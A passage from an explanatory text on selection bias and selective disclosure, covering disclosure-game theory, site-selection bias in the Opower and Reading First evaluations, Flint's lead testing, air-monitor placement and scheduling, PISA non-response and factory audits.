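| 40 | 50% → 75% | 59.0% → 64.5% | 54.2 → 57.3 |
| 70 | 50% → 0% | 29.2% → 33.7% | 69.9 → 68.4 |

The approval rates come from the human pairs, while the evaluators' points also include those of evaluators who faced the computer. Degan and colleagues calculated both from how often players made each choice, to remove the luck of the bins. The researcher gained from selection at the middle and high costs but not at the low one, although they write in their abstract that he always benefits. He gained at the high cost even though fully rational evaluators would have approved nothing there. The evaluators gained from selection at the low and middle costs and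 lost at the high one, much as the theory predicts. At a cost of 70, they would have done better to reject everything and keep their 70 points.

The experiment was small. The blind rounds always came first, so practice may explain part of the evaluators' improvement at the lower costs. The study later appeared in the *Canadian Journal of Economics* as *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (2023).

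### Silence as bad news

The rules of the exam fix how many answers the examiner sees, but in other settings the measured party can often show as much or as little as it likes. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that this freedom may not help a party with poor results.

Suppose every clinic manager has a certified score, and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Managers can show their scores or keep quiet, but cannot forge them. If everyone kept quiet, readers would assume each clinic had the average score, 50. Managers with more than 50 would then show their scores. The silent clinics would now average 25, so managers with more than 25 would show theirs too, and the average among silent clinics would drop to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a clinic with a score of 0 has no reason to disclose. Readers then assume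 that a silent clinic has the worst possible score, so nearly every manager discloses without any law requiring it.

In the exam model, the same logic would lead a candidate who could hand in any number of answers to reveal the whole batch. Di Tillio and colleagues point out that an examiner may not want this, because reading takes time. If extra questions take the candidate little effort and the noise is normally distributed, the examiner can do better by committing to read only one answer and letting the candidate search for a good one.

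The argument works only if readers assume the worst about whatever is withheld, and the Montreal evaluators who approved projects after a blue ball were not that suspicious. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports a related failure in another laboratory experiment. Senders with two attributes to disclose instead of one revealed more unfavourable information because they expected readers to judge omissions more harshly, but readers did not become more sceptical.

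### When there may be nothing to disclose

Ronald Dye raised a different objection in 1985, which holds even if readers reason perfectly. A silent party may have no score to report. If readers cannot tell a manager who is hiding a score from one whose clinic was never scored, they cannot assume that every silent manager is hiding a bad score.

Suppose a quarter of the clinics have no score, for reasons unrelated to their quality. Unravelling then stops at 33. Managers with scores above 33 show them, and those with lower scores stay silent, so readers can't tell them from managers with no score. Half of all clinics are now silent. Half of these have no score and average 50, and the rest are hiding scores that average 17. Readers who put every silent clinic at 33 are therefore right on average, though they underrate the unscored clinics and overrate those hiding a score. If only 1% of clinics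 had no score, managers with scores below 9 could still pass as unscored. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a similar equilibrium, in which a sender with only bad signals reports having none.

A reader who does not know how many tests a party ran may suspect that there are undisclosed unfavourable results but cannot tell whether any exist. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models this case. The sender can run additional experiments in private, and the reader learns of one only if the sender discloses its outcome.

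A sender can select data favourably and still include some unfavourable results. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) describes a nearly optimal strategy, which is to claim a somewhat inflated quality and supply a large body of data that looks just as it would if the claim were true. The software team with 500 passes and 500 failures could claim a pass rate of 80% and hand over all 500 passes with 125 of the failures. The records would be genuine and the mixture plausible. An assessor with an attempt list, a full record of everything the team tried, would see that 375 failures were missing.

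The paper adds that extra data help the sender persuade even when the data are uninformative, so parties may collect too much when data are cheap. A developer that privately tests several variants of an AI model and publishes the best score has the same incentive.

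## Programme evaluations run only where the host agreed

Suppose the health authority wants to know whether a training course would improve its 200 clinics. In the 50 clinics with keen managers, the course would raise the share of patients who get the right treatment by 12 percentage points. In the other 150 it would add 4 points, so the average gain across all 200 would be 6 points. Ten managers, all keen, agree to host a trial. At each clinic, researchers draw lots to decide which nurses take the course, then compare the two groups' patients.

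The researchers assigned nurses to the two groups by lot, so each comparison is fair, but they let managers choose which clinics took part. The trials' estimate that the course adds about 12 points is correct for those ten clinics. An authority that expected the same gain everywhere would get half of it.

A host's willingness matters, under the three-factor formula of Olsen and colleagues, only if it is correlated with how much the programme would achieve there. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, explains that an analyst who applies the result from one trial site to another site must assume that the effect is the same at both, after allowing for measured differences between the people there. This assumption is rarely plausible. An analyst with results from many sites can assume less, because the effects may differ as long as the differences average out, as they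 would if the researchers had chosen the sites at random.

Researchers rarely design social experiments to represent the population of interest. Vaganay cites a review of 273 randomised social experiments, only seven of which were designed that way. In the working version of his paper, Allcott (2012) describes the evaluation of a US job-training programme that began in 1982 and ran at 600 sites. The evaluators had hoped to pick sites at random within groups of similar ones. They approached 200, and 16 agreed to a trial. Several economists suspected that the 16 were unusual, but the data could not settle the question. With about 270 people per site, the estimates were too noisy to show even that the effect varied between sites.

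### Ten sites and the 101 that followed

To measure this bias, a researcher needs many trials of the same programme, and Opower, an American company, happened to produce them. It sends households a two-page letter on behalf of their electricity utility, with energy-saving tips and a chart comparing their electricity use with that of their 100 nearest neighbours in similar-sized houses. Nearly every utility that bought the service withheld the letters from a random control group. By February 2013, 58 utilities had run 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million households, or about one in 12 in the United States. Some utilities ran several trials with different groups of customers, and Allcott counts each trial as a site.

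The letters varied little from site to site. Households did not have to sign up, and only 0.6% of those sent letters opted out in the first year. Almost all the selection therefore happened when utilities decided whether to join and which customers to include.

Allcott had records for about 508,000 households at the first ten sites and summary results for all 111 sites. He asked how well someone with only the early records could have predicted the average effect at the other 101. Four characteristics clearly changed how much a household saved: its electricity use relative to its neighbours, electric heating, a swimming pool and the size of the house. To allow for them, he used a regression to predict savings from the later sites' average characteristics and, separately, gave more weight to early households that resembled the later ones.

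| | Cut in electricity use in the first year |
|---|---|
| First ten sites, measured | 1.67% |
| Next 101 sites, predicted by regression | 1.92% |
| Next 101 sites, predicted by reweighting | 1.66% |
| Next 101 sites, measured | 1.26% |

The predictions were too high by 0.66 and 0.41 percentage points, or between a third and a half of the true effect. Households served by the country's 882 larger utilities spend about $138 billion a year on electricity, so for a national programme the error would be $560 million to $920 million in the first year.

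The regression made the forecast worse than no adjustment. About 28% of homes at the later sites had electric heating, compared with 12% at the early ones, and in the early trials such homes had saved about one percentage point more than others. This reasonably suggested larger savings at the later sites, but some factor missing from Allcott's household data more than offset the difference. Across the 101 sites, his predictions did not show which sites would save more than others.

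The true effects ranged from 0.5% to 2.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.45 points. A simple average of the first ten trials is 1.74%, and the average of all 111 is 1.31%, a difference of 0.43 points. The calculation used for the vaccine surveys gives an effective sample size of (0.45 ÷ 0.43)², or about 1.1 sites. The first ten trials were sound and included half a million households, but they predicted the overall average about as well as a trial at one randomly chosen site.

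Savings kept falling as the programme spread. Sites that started a year later saved 0.17 percentage points less on average, and the 46 sites that started after January 2012 averaged 1.05%. In 2014, a journalist at *Wired* was still reporting consistent savings of around 2%. The study that inspired the letters also fits the pattern. Researchers hung neighbour comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, and the effects were three to six times as large as at Opower's first ten sites, though delivery by hand may account for some of the difference.

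### Why the early sites saved more

Opower's founders began with people they knew, then called other utilities that might be interested. They talked to 50 to 100 utilities to sign up the first ten. The company's president told Allcott that neither side had much idea whether the letters would work on a large scale, let alone where they would work best. The president is not a neutral source, but the early contracts paid a fixed fee with no bonus for larger savings, and without any results, it would have been hard to pick the most responsive utilities.

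Allcott looked for characteristics that made a utility more likely to join and also changed the size of the savings. The clearest was a mixture of high income and environmentalism, which he measured with data such as hybrid-car ownership, Green Party votes and state conservation rules. Utilities in such areas joined earlier, and their customers responded more. By 2013, 97% of Opower's partners were in states that required utilities to run conservation programmes, compared with 55% of other utilities. This pattern may have arisen without managers considering how their customers would respond, because voters who care about conservation get rules that push their utility to buy Opower's letters and are also more inclined to turn down the heating when a letter arrives.

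Investor-owned utilities have little reason to help customers use less electricity unless the state makes them, and most waited to join until the early results were in and the rules had tightened. Their customers cut their use by about half a percentage point less than cooperatives' customers did, perhaps because they are less likely to trust or read the company's letters.

Within a utility, managers often deliberately started with the customers who used the most electricity. These households have more to cut and compare less well with their neighbours. Each further site at the same utility saved 0.09 points less than the one before, and about a third of that drop disappears when Allcott controls for customers' electricity use. Starting with heavy users made business sense, because a utility that can write to only some of its customers should write first to those who will save the most, but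 it would be a mistake to treat their savings as a forecast for everyone else.

The utility characteristics Allcott measured together explain just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites. The rest is unexplained, so even all 111 trials are an uncertain guide to the whole country. If the trials' average effect held nationwide, the letters would save $1.80 billion in their first year. After adjusting for how Opower's partners differ from other utilities, Allcott estimates $1.45 billion, and he warns that unmeasured differences could still bias this estimate.

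### Lenders and hospitals that work with researchers

Other fields rarely have a long series of identical trials, but researchers can often check whether the hosts resemble other organisations. Allcott did this for microfinance institutions, which make small loans, mostly to poor people. Of 1,903 lenders in a global database, 35 had worked with researchers on randomised trials. These 35 differed clearly from the rest on six of the eight characteristics he compared.

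| | Lenders that hosted trials | Other lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of borrowers | 850,000 | 50,000 |
| Average loan balance | $580 | $1,440 |
| Age | 22 years | 14 years |
| Share that are non-profit | 37% | 64% |
| Borrowers per member of staff | 220 | 130 |
| Cost per borrower | $100 | $180 |

A trial needs many borrowers and a competent partner, so researchers end up with large, established lenders. We can't tell from the comparison whether the trials overstate or understate what microfinance does elsewhere. A large, experienced lender may carry out a new repayment scheme more reliably than a small one. But the partners' smaller loans suggest that fewer of their borrowers default. As Allcott points out, a scheme that prevents defaults might then achieve more at other lenders, which would have more defaults to prevent.

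He found similar differences among US hospitals. Those that had hosted clinical trials were larger, did more surgery and had lower death rates from heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. But they had more complications, and their patients rated the doctors and nurses as worse at explaining things.

Surgery also shows how much the choice of host can matter to patients. In the 1990s, the Asymptomatic Carotid Artery Study tested an operation that clears a narrowed artery in the neck to prevent strokes. According to Vaganay, the organisers accepted only surgeons with excellent safety records. They turned away 40% of applicants at first and later barred surgeons whose patients did badly. A review of 46 sets of published results from the following five years found that deaths from the operation were eight times as common as in the trial, and that strokes and deaths together were about three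 times as common. Some of those surgeons may have had sicker patients, so the screening may not explain the whole gap. But the operation is worth having only if it is less risky than leaving the artery alone, so the trial's results could mislead a patient whose local surgeon would not have been admitted, even if they were accurate for the surgeons who took part.

In this trial, the organisers deliberately chose which hospitals took part. That selection would have done little harm if other hospitals had applied the same standard before offering the operation. Allcott reports that use of the operation nearly doubled after this trial and a similar one, and that death rates were significantly higher at hospitals that had not taken part.

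### School districts where the effect was smaller

In all the evidence on effects so far, hosts did better than the rest, but researchers found the opposite in American schools. *Estimates of External Bias in Impact Evaluations that Select Sites Purposively* (Bell, Orr and colleagues, 2012) describes their method. They needed a programme whose effect they could estimate everywhere, including in districts that would never have volunteered for a study. They used Reading First, a federal programme to improve the teaching of reading in the early years of school, because an earlier evaluation had gathered data from every district in several states.

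The researchers first estimated the effect of Reading First on achievement in all of those districts. They then estimated it again using only the districts that had taken part in an evaluation of another programme. The difference between the two estimates is the error they would have made by evaluating Reading First only in those districts. They repeated this with the districts from other evaluations. The 2012 outline mentions 15 states and 12 evaluations. *Assessing Methods to Reduce the External Validity Bias*, a later conference paper, describes panel data covering nine states and 11 evaluations, all funded by the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education.

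Bell, Olsen and colleagues (2016) report in *Estimates of External Validity Bias When Impact Evaluations Select Sites Nonrandomly* that the estimate from participating districts was, on average, 0.10 standard deviations too low. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile nationally to about the 54th. If a reading programme raised scores by 0.10 standard deviations across the population, an evaluation with this bias would find no effect.

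The districts on these lists had agreed to studies of other programmes, not of Reading First, so the result reflects the kind of district that ends up in federal research. A district might behave differently when choosing a programme that it expects to suit its own schools. The evaluators also decided which districts to approach, and the lists don't separate the evaluators' choices from the districts'. The comparison relies on existing student data instead of a new randomised trial in every district. If the estimates of Reading First's effect were wrong by different amounts in the two groups of districts, part of the 0.10 would be measurement error.

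Members of the same team found that participating districts tended to be larger and more urban, and to have lower test results, than the districts that might have adopted the programmes under study. *External Validity in U.S. Education Research*, an analysis of 534 trials of 309 educational programmes, likewise reports that pupils in the trials were less often white and more often poor than the pupils for whom the programmes were intended. These differences probably arise partly because one agreement with a big-city district gives researchers access to dozens of schools, and because many federal programmes are aimed at poor children.

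It is not known why such districts gained less from Reading First. A large district may find it harder to get hundreds of teachers to change how they teach. It may also already run several reading schemes, so that another adds little. Allcott mentions this second possibility as a general reason why trials could understate an effect, since organisations willing to test new ideas have often adopted many of them. Neither explanation is obvious in advance, and someone who knew only that the participating districts had weaker readers could just as well have predicted larger gains, because their pupils had more to learn.

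### What makes a willing host better or worse than average

Environmental concern led utilities to buy Opower's letters and customers to act on them, so the first hosts also had the most responsive customers. The districts in the Reading First comparison, by contrast, had joined other studies for reasons that had little to do with Reading First. Their size, location and poverty made them likely hosts for federal research, and some of the same features apparently made Reading First less effective.

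This suggests, as a rough rule, that hosts who choose a programme because it suits them tend to make it look better than it is. Hosts who join because they are used to working with researchers could bias the result in either direction, depending on what else they have in common. Two cases are too few to confirm the rule, and they measure different gaps. Allcott compared early volunteers with later ones, while Bell and colleagues compared participating districts with a whole population.

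The direction of a selection bias can also change within one programme. Investor-owned utilities were rare among Opower's first partners, which helped make the early savings unusually high. By 2013, 74% of partners were investor-owned, compared with 15% of other utilities. Their smaller savings lowered the average of the 111 sites relative to what the country as a whole could expect, but the partners' richer and more environmentalist customers raised it by more. An analyst who estimated a correction for ownership from the first ten sites and applied it to all 111 would have adjusted for ownership in the wrong direction.

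### Whether a trial elsewhere is still the better guide

If trials at willing sites can be this far off, an evaluator might prefer to study more typical sites without randomising, since hosts are more likely to accept a study that needs no control group. Allcott tested this idea on Opower's first ten sites, using methods from a paper he had published in 2011. He ignored the control groups and compared households' electricity use before and after the letters began, adjusting for the weather. This gave a saving of 2.92%, while the randomised trials at the same sites had found 1.67%. When he also allowed for changes in electricity use at other utilities in the same state, the estimate was 2.88%.

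Both figures are wrong by at least 1.2 points, about two to three times the error from using the early trials to predict the later sites. Allcott also predicted each of the ten sites' results from trials at the other nine. A plain average of the nine typically missed by 0.41 points, while the before-and-after comparison at the site itself missed by 2.10. This test somewhat favours the trials, because all ten sites were early adopters and it leaves out the difference between early and late sites, but the trials also did better in the harder test of predicting the later sites. A World Bank blog post on his work therefore defends impact evaluations, but urges researchers to compare their hosts with the places where the programme may go next.

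How far this defence extends to other programmes depends on the size of two errors. Relying on a trial from elsewhere introduces an error equal to the difference in the effect between the two places, while a before-and-after study mistakenly includes the effect of whatever else changed at the same time. Opower's letters cut electricity use by only one or two per cent, and a household's use can easily change by more than that when someone loses a job or buys a new fridge, so a before-and-after study is unlikely to measure their effect accurately. It would do better with a programme whose effects are large and vary a great deal between sites, at a time when little else is changing. The carotid operation comes closer to meeting these conditions, at least for its risks, so a hospital can learn more about its operative death rate by counting its own deaths than from a trial with hand-picked surgeons.

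The defence also does not settle whether researchers should accept whichever sites come forward. Given how much effects varied across Opower's 111 sites, the average for ten sites chosen at random would typically have missed the overall average by about 0.14 points, compared with 0.43 for the first ten to join. Allcott found that when sites were added in the order they joined, the running average did not come close to the accuracy of a random draw until between 80 and 100 sites were included.

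## Inspections and official tests where the inspected party supplies the sites, days or people

Cities and counties have more to lose from failing an official test than utilities had from an unsuccessful trial of Opower's letters. A city whose tap water fails a lead test has to warn its residents and may have to replace pipes, and a county that breaks a federal air-quality limit can lose road funding. Yet cities often choose which taps are tested, and local governments run many of the air monitors. They have a motive to select favourably, but official rules also leave room for unintentional selection, and the records don't always show whether the selection was deliberate.

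### How Flint chose its taps

In April 2014, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began treating water from the Flint River. Detroit had added orthophosphate, a chemical that coats the inside of pipes and keeps lead out of the water. Flint did not add it, and more lead began to leach from its pipes.

The federal Lead and Copper Rule requires cities to test tap water in the homes where lead is most likely. At least half of the samples must come from homes with a lead service line (the pipe that connects a building to the water main), if the city has enough of them. If more than 10% of the samples contain over 15 parts per billion (ppb) of lead, the city must act. The target population is the high-risk homes, so even a random sample of the whole city would understate their lead levels.

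Flint chose the homes for its water tests and certified that they qualified, and Michigan's Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) did not check. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *2016 Review of the MDEQ Drinking Water Program* (2017) quotes a 1991 letter in which MDEQ said it knew too little about the pipes to "second guess the sites certified by the public water supplies".

Flint reported that every home it tested in 2014 and 2015 had a lead service line. In November 2015, the Michigan Department of Environmental Quality compared the 324 addresses that Flint had tested since 1992 with the city's own pipe records and could match only 46. The records confirmed a lead line at six of these, listed copper at 26 and gave no information for 14. Pieper, Martin and colleagues, in *Evaluating Water Lead Levels During the Flint Water Crisis*, used a later database and found lead lines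 at only seven of the 69 sites that counted in the first half of 2015, although the rule called for at least 35. The database is right about 82% of the time, so the true number may differ.

The false certificates do not show that Flint avoided lead lines on purpose. Langkjær-Bain, in *The murky tale of Flint's deceptive water data*, reports that city officials later admitted they did not know which homes had lead lines, which would have made those homes hard to avoid deliberately. Michigan Public (2017), a radio network, found a similar case in Battle Creek, where the water operator claimed in a 1992 document that the city had no homes with lead lines as the state defined them, though it has an estimated 4,000.

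### Two readings out of 71

Flint collected 71 samples in the first half of 2015, and MDEQ told it to leave out two. One, at 20 ppb, came from a business, while the rule's highest-risk category covers single-family homes. The other, at 104 ppb, came from the home of LeeAnne Walters, which had a filter. Walters was pressing officials about the water.

A city passes or fails based on the 90th percentile of its readings, the level that nine in ten do not exceed. *Quantiles and the Flint water crisis* (2017), a blog post by a statistician at the software company SAS, lists all 71 readings. The highest ten are listed below, with asterisks marking the two that MDEQ removed.

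| Position | 62 | 63 | 64 | 65 | 66 | 67 | 68 | 69 | 70 | 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead (ppb) | 11 | 13 | 18 | 20* | 21 | 22 | 29 | 43 | 43 | 104* |

MDEQ finds the 90th percentile by interpolating between readings. With 71 readings, the position is 0.9 × 71 = 63.9, nine-tenths of the way from the 63rd reading (13 ppb) to the 64th (18 ppb), which gives 17.5 ppb. With 69 readings, the position is 62.1, a tenth of the way from the 62nd reading (11 ppb) to the 63rd (13 ppb), which gives 11.2 ppb. The official figure was 11 ppb.

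Counting the high readings gives the same result. Eight of the 71 readings (11.3%) were above 15 ppb before the removals, and six of 69 (8.7%) were afterward.

Removing either reading alone would have been enough, because it would have left seven high readings out of 70, exactly 10%, and the city has to act only if more than 10% are high. The 90th percentile would have been 13 ppb. Michigan Public's *How dropping two of Flint's lead test numbers changed things* (2015) put it at 15.5 ppb, still over the limit, because it used a different convention for percentiles. The two conventions give different results here because no reading fell between 13 and 18 ppb.

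On this count, excluding the business, which the rule supports, would by itself have brought Flint under the limit. But the city had taken further samples at Walters's house, and MDEQ left those out too. The rule generally bars samples from taps with filters designed to remove inorganic contaminants such as lead. MDEQ's file did not show whether Walters's filter was of this kind. One of the later samples came from a basement tap ahead of the filter, and it counted only if that tap was in a bathroom or kitchen. EPA calculated the 90th percentile for each possibility, excluding the business each time.

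| | Basement tap not in a bathroom or kitchen | Basement tap in a bathroom or kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Filter designed to remove inorganic contaminants | 11 ppb | 13 ppb |
| Filter not designed to remove them | 18 ppb | 20 ppb |

Flint's compliance therefore depended on what kind of filter one family had installed, which nobody had recorded. EPA faulted MDEQ for failing to document its decision. It also found no record that MDEQ had investigated all the other samples, which seems more serious. If an assessor looks for reasons to exclude only the high readings, the result will be too low even if every reason is valid. Langkjær-Bain points out that some of the low readings may also have come from businesses or from homes with filters. Most of the 69 remaining sites lacked the lead line that Flint had certified they had.

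The sample was also too small to show that the water met the limit, even if the city had chosen its homes perfectly. The 90th percentile of the 69 readings that MDEQ kept was 11 ppb, but the 95% confidence interval from SAS runs from 8 to 43 ppb.

### What independent sampling found

In August 2015, residents and researchers from Virginia Tech handed out 300 test kits across Flint and got 277 back, of which 268 gave valid samples. The 90th percentile for lead was 26.8 ppb, and 17% of the samples were above 15 ppb. The researchers had no list of lead lines, so they relied on volunteers, and only 32 of the homes had one. To estimate what a legal test would have found, Pieper and colleagues combined these 32 homes with 32 others drawn at random and repeated the draw ten times. The average result was 31.7 ppb.

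Worried residents may have been more likely to volunteer, which would push the figure up. In August 2017, 145 of the same homes gave a 90th percentile of 7.9 ppb. The state's official results that year were 7 and 6 ppb, from a sample it had confirmed as legal. This small gap is some evidence that volunteering did not greatly inflate the earlier figure, since a large bias might have produced a wider gap in 2017 too. However, any gap would be harder to see at such low levels.

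The shortage of homes with lead lines, which Pieper and colleagues blame for the low official figures, seems, from their own data, to be only part of the explanation. About 12% of their homes had lead lines, close to the 10% in the official sample, but they found 26.8 ppb where the city had reported 11. Raising the share to 50% added only about 5 ppb to their estimate. Restoring the two readings raises the official figure to 17.5 ppb, still 9 ppb below theirs.

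Chance, the time of year and the sampling instructions may each account for some of that. Flint told residents to run the cold tap for at least five minutes before leaving the water to stand overnight, which can wash lead out of the pipes. It also gave them narrow-necked bottles that they could fill only from a gently running tap. These measurement faults would have lowered the readings however the city had chosen the homes.

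It is well documented that MDEQ had two high readings removed and that this changed the result, but it is less clear whether the officials meant to hide a failure. MDEQ had a stake in the outcome because it had let Flint switch to river water without requiring the usual corrosion treatment. Mike Glasgow, who ran the city's testing, told investigators that two MDEQ officials, Stephen Busch and Michael Prysby, had told him by phone to manipulate the report (Michigan Public, 2016). The state denied altering the test. Prosecutors charged both men with tampering but dropped the felony charges when the men pleaded no contest to misdemeanours (Michigan Public, 2018), so neither man faced a trial that could have settled the question.

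Flint has since replaced nearly 11,000 lead lines, and few single-family homes now qualify for the test. According to the State of Michigan's *Flint water enters 10th year of lead testing compliance* (2026), the latest round covered 61 sites known to have lead lines, 16 of them businesses or multi-family buildings. A business like the one MDEQ excluded in 2015 could count today.

### Where local regulators put air monitors

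US law limits outdoor air pollution, and state and local regulators design the monitoring networks used to check whether each county meets the limits. These regulators also suffer if a county fails, because its factories then face stricter permits and more inspections. If the failure persists, the federal government can block highway projects there.

A regulator can influence pollution readings by choosing where to put a monitor. Earlier work had found signs that regulators avoid pollution hotspots. *Discrimination in Ambient Air Pollution Monitoring?* (Grainger and Schreiber, 2019) examined whether the income and race of local residents also play a part. It divided the map into small cells and used satellite estimates of nitrogen dioxide, a gas from traffic and power plants, to study which cells contain monitors. According to *Corbett A. Grainger*, a profile by the German research institute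 CESifo, the main finding of his work with Schreiber is that local regulators tend to choose relatively clean places when federal oversight is limited.

The amount of pollution the monitors miss is harder to determine. The places that regulators passed over have no ground instruments, so independent estimates have to come from satellites. In Undark's *States may seek to hide air pollution from EPA, experts suggest* (2022), the economist Meredith Fowlie calls satellite-based estimates "informed guesses coming out of a very challenging prediction exercise", while monitors measure pollution directly. She still thinks the estimates are useful for showing what the monitors may be missing.

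Regulators may also have an innocent reason for placing a monitor away from a hotspot. They usually put monitors where many people live, to measure what the population breathes, and the worst pollution may be beside a factory with few neighbours. The pattern in the satellite comparison fits avoidance, but it does not show what any particular official intended. The rules let regulators choose the sites, so even a strategic choice would not necessarily have broken them.

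### Pollution on days without monitoring

The choice of days is easier to study, because the EPA posts the sampling calendar for the coming year on its website. The EPA lets many sites measure fine particles only one day in six, because measuring them by hand is expensive. According to EPA data from 1993, a site cost about $21,000 a year if it sampled every sixth day and about $41,000 if it sampled daily.

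*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings to compare pollution on the monitored day with pollution on the other five days, at 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on an average unmonitored day than on a monitored one, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another, so pollution dipped only on the monitored day.

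Almost nothing else runs on a six-day cycle, but Zou also looked for the dip where nobody had a reason to produce one. He found none around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors for other pollutants that had no legal limit. When one-in-six-day sites closed, the dip there disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored. This suggests that someone had been cutting pollution on those days, not shifting it to other days.

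The sampling schedule was fair, since it didn't depend on pollution levels. The bias arose because the schedule was public, so local actors could make the sampled days cleaner than the rest.

An annual average from these monitors leaves out the five dirtier days in each cycle, so a gap of 1.6% makes it understate the true average by five-sixths of that, or 1.3%, which would rarely matter. But the gap was over 7% when the county's particle level in the previous month had exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre, then the annual limit, and close to zero when the air had been clean. If a gap of 7% lasted all year, the true average would be about 15.3 when the monitor showed 14.5, and a county over the limit would pass. This estimate is rough because the satellite passes once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., and measures particles in the whole column of air instead of at ground level.

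Satellite data cannot establish who cut the pollution, but Zou thinks local governments were involved, since factories seldom see last month's readings and would struggle to coordinate by themselves. His most direct evidence comes from "Action Day" warnings, in which local agencies ask people to drive less and save energy when they expect bad air. Agencies have some discretion over when to issue these warnings, and among the 6,232 issued between 2004 and 2013, Zou found that agencies were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. He estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced about 100 of the warnings.

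Issuing a warning on a day of bad air is legal and helps the people who breathe it. But when warnings follow the monitoring schedule, they distort the measurement, and residents get no warning on equally bad days when the monitor is off. There is strong evidence of a response to the schedule, but weaker evidence about who organised it.

### Monitors that stop when the air is bad

A monitor can also fail to record on a scheduled day. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) examines whether this happens more often when local governments have issued an air-quality alert. An alert is based on the government's own forecast, so officials know in advance that a high reading is likely.

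One study first examined an air pollution monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, that officials were suspected of deliberately switching off during the 2013 "Bridgegate" traffic jam. The monitor's sampling rate was 33% lower on pollution-alert days. The study then applied a statistical test to more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas.

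Suppose pollution is 10 units on 90% of days and 20 units on the other 10%, when there is an alert. The true average is 11. If the monitor works on 90% of ordinary days but only 60% of alert days, it will record an average of 10.7, which is 3% too low, and 7% of its recorded days will be at the high level instead of 10%. Missing alert days therefore distort the result more when a legal limit applies to the worst days of the year, as one of the US limits on fine particles does, than when it applies to the average.

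Switching off a monitor to avoid a high reading would be manipulation, unlike placing one badly. The test cannot establish by itself that officials did this, because instruments also break down and need servicing, and conditions on polluted days could conceivably make some of them fail more often. An investigator should ask for the maintenance logs from the 14 areas.

### Schools and pupils who do not take the PISA test

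Every few years, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tests samples of 15-year-olds in its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA). Governments care about the rankings. Michael Gove used England's results to justify sweeping school reforms when he was education secretary. The organisers sample schools and then pupils within each school. If a school refuses, a replacement may take its place. Countries can also exclude some pupils, for example because of special needs, and other pupils refuse or are absent on the day.

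If a share m of the pupils miss the test, and they would have scored g points lower on average than those who sat it, the published average is too high by m × g. In 2018, about 17% of the sampled pupils in participating UK schools were absent or refused, according to FFT Education Datalab, a research group. If they would have scored 30 points lower on average, the UK average would be about 5 points too high, unless the weighting corrected for it. Schools that refused to take part could increase or offset this error.

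In 2018, so few of the chosen schools in England and Northern Ireland took part that both had to check whether the refusals had biased their results. England's check compared schools that took part with those that did not, and the originally sampled schools with their replacements. Tes, a British education magazine, reported that the OECD's technical advisers were satisfied that non-response had caused no notable bias, which would leave England's results fully comparable with those of other countries.

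John Jerrim, an education researcher who has written extensively about PISA, disagreed. He told Tes that clear evidence from England and Wales showed the sample had systematically left out some lower-achieving pupils. Wales did not have to run a bias check. He also objected that the national and international reports said the English check had gone well but gave no details, so outsiders could not judge it. In a letter that Tes published, he asked the UK Statistics Authority to carry out an independent review.

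Jerrim's evidence shows who was missing, but not that a ministry or a head teacher removed weak pupils to raise the score. A school may decline because it doesn't want to lose a morning of lessons, and pupils who are often absent tend to do worse in tests. The two sides also answered slightly different questions. Refusing schools might resemble participating ones, as the OECD's advisers concluded, while the absent pupils within each school were weaker than their classmates.

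Jake Anders, Jerrim and other colleagues raised the same objection to Canada's results for 2015. Canada lost pupils to special-needs exclusions, schools that declined to take part and absences on the day. Losses that look modest at each stage compound. If 95% of pupils are eligible, 85% of schools agree and 83% of their pupils turn up, the test reaches only 67% of the age group. Nobody knows how the missing pupils would have scored, so Anders and his colleagues worked out how Canada's rank would change under different assumptions.

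The OECD has become more open about such shortfalls. In its 2022 results, it put an asterisk beside the UK, Canada and several others that had missed one or more of its sampling standards. The asterisk marks a possible error but does not show its size or direction.

### Workers whom auditors interview in factories

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check conditions at the factories that supply them. The auditors inspect the building, read the payroll and interview some of the workers, usually over a few days at most. Under a good protocol, the auditors choose which workers to interview and talk to them without a manager present. But they depend on the factory for the list of workers, the shift rota and the supervisors who release people from the production line.

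Suppose a factory has 1,000 workers, of whom 300 do unpaid overtime. An agency employs 200 of the workers, including 150 of the 300, and they are not on the factory's payroll. An auditor who interviews 30 workers chosen at random from the whole site can expect nine to report unpaid overtime. If she chooses them at random from the payroll instead, she can expect only about six, because the payroll omits half of the affected workers. If supervisors also release affected workers half as readily as others, perhaps saying they are too busy, she can expect about three. Her estimate of the share of workers doing unpaid overtime would then be about 10% instead of 30%, even if everyone she interviewed told the truth.

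Some of this can happen without managers hiding anything. If the audit covers only direct employees, its scope excludes agency workers. Handing over a shortened list or sending an outspoken worker home for the day is manipulation. Coaching the workers who stay is another common complaint, but it leads to false reporting, not selection bias.

Of the four cases, this one has the weakest evidence. Most of it is testimony from workers, former auditors and campaign groups, which is good evidence that managers sometimes interfere but not of how often they do so or how much difference it makes. People tend to come forward about the worst factories, so the testimony is also a selected sample. To measure the bias, a researcher would need to choose a second group of workers from a complete list of the factory's workforce, interview them, preferably away from the site, and compare their answers with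 the answers the auditor collected. An audit firm that wants the factory's business again also has a reason to be lenient, so a clean report may reflect the auditor's choices as well as the manager's.

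## How to detect that a sample was favourably chosen

An inspector who receives a list of 20 of 200 clinics can ask the health authority how it chose them, but she may not get a full answer, and even the official who wrote the list may not know all the reasons. How much the inspector can find out independently depends on what she knows, or can learn, about the other 180 clinics. She may have a register that describes them, the money to visit a few, or only a count.

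### Comparing the sample with the population

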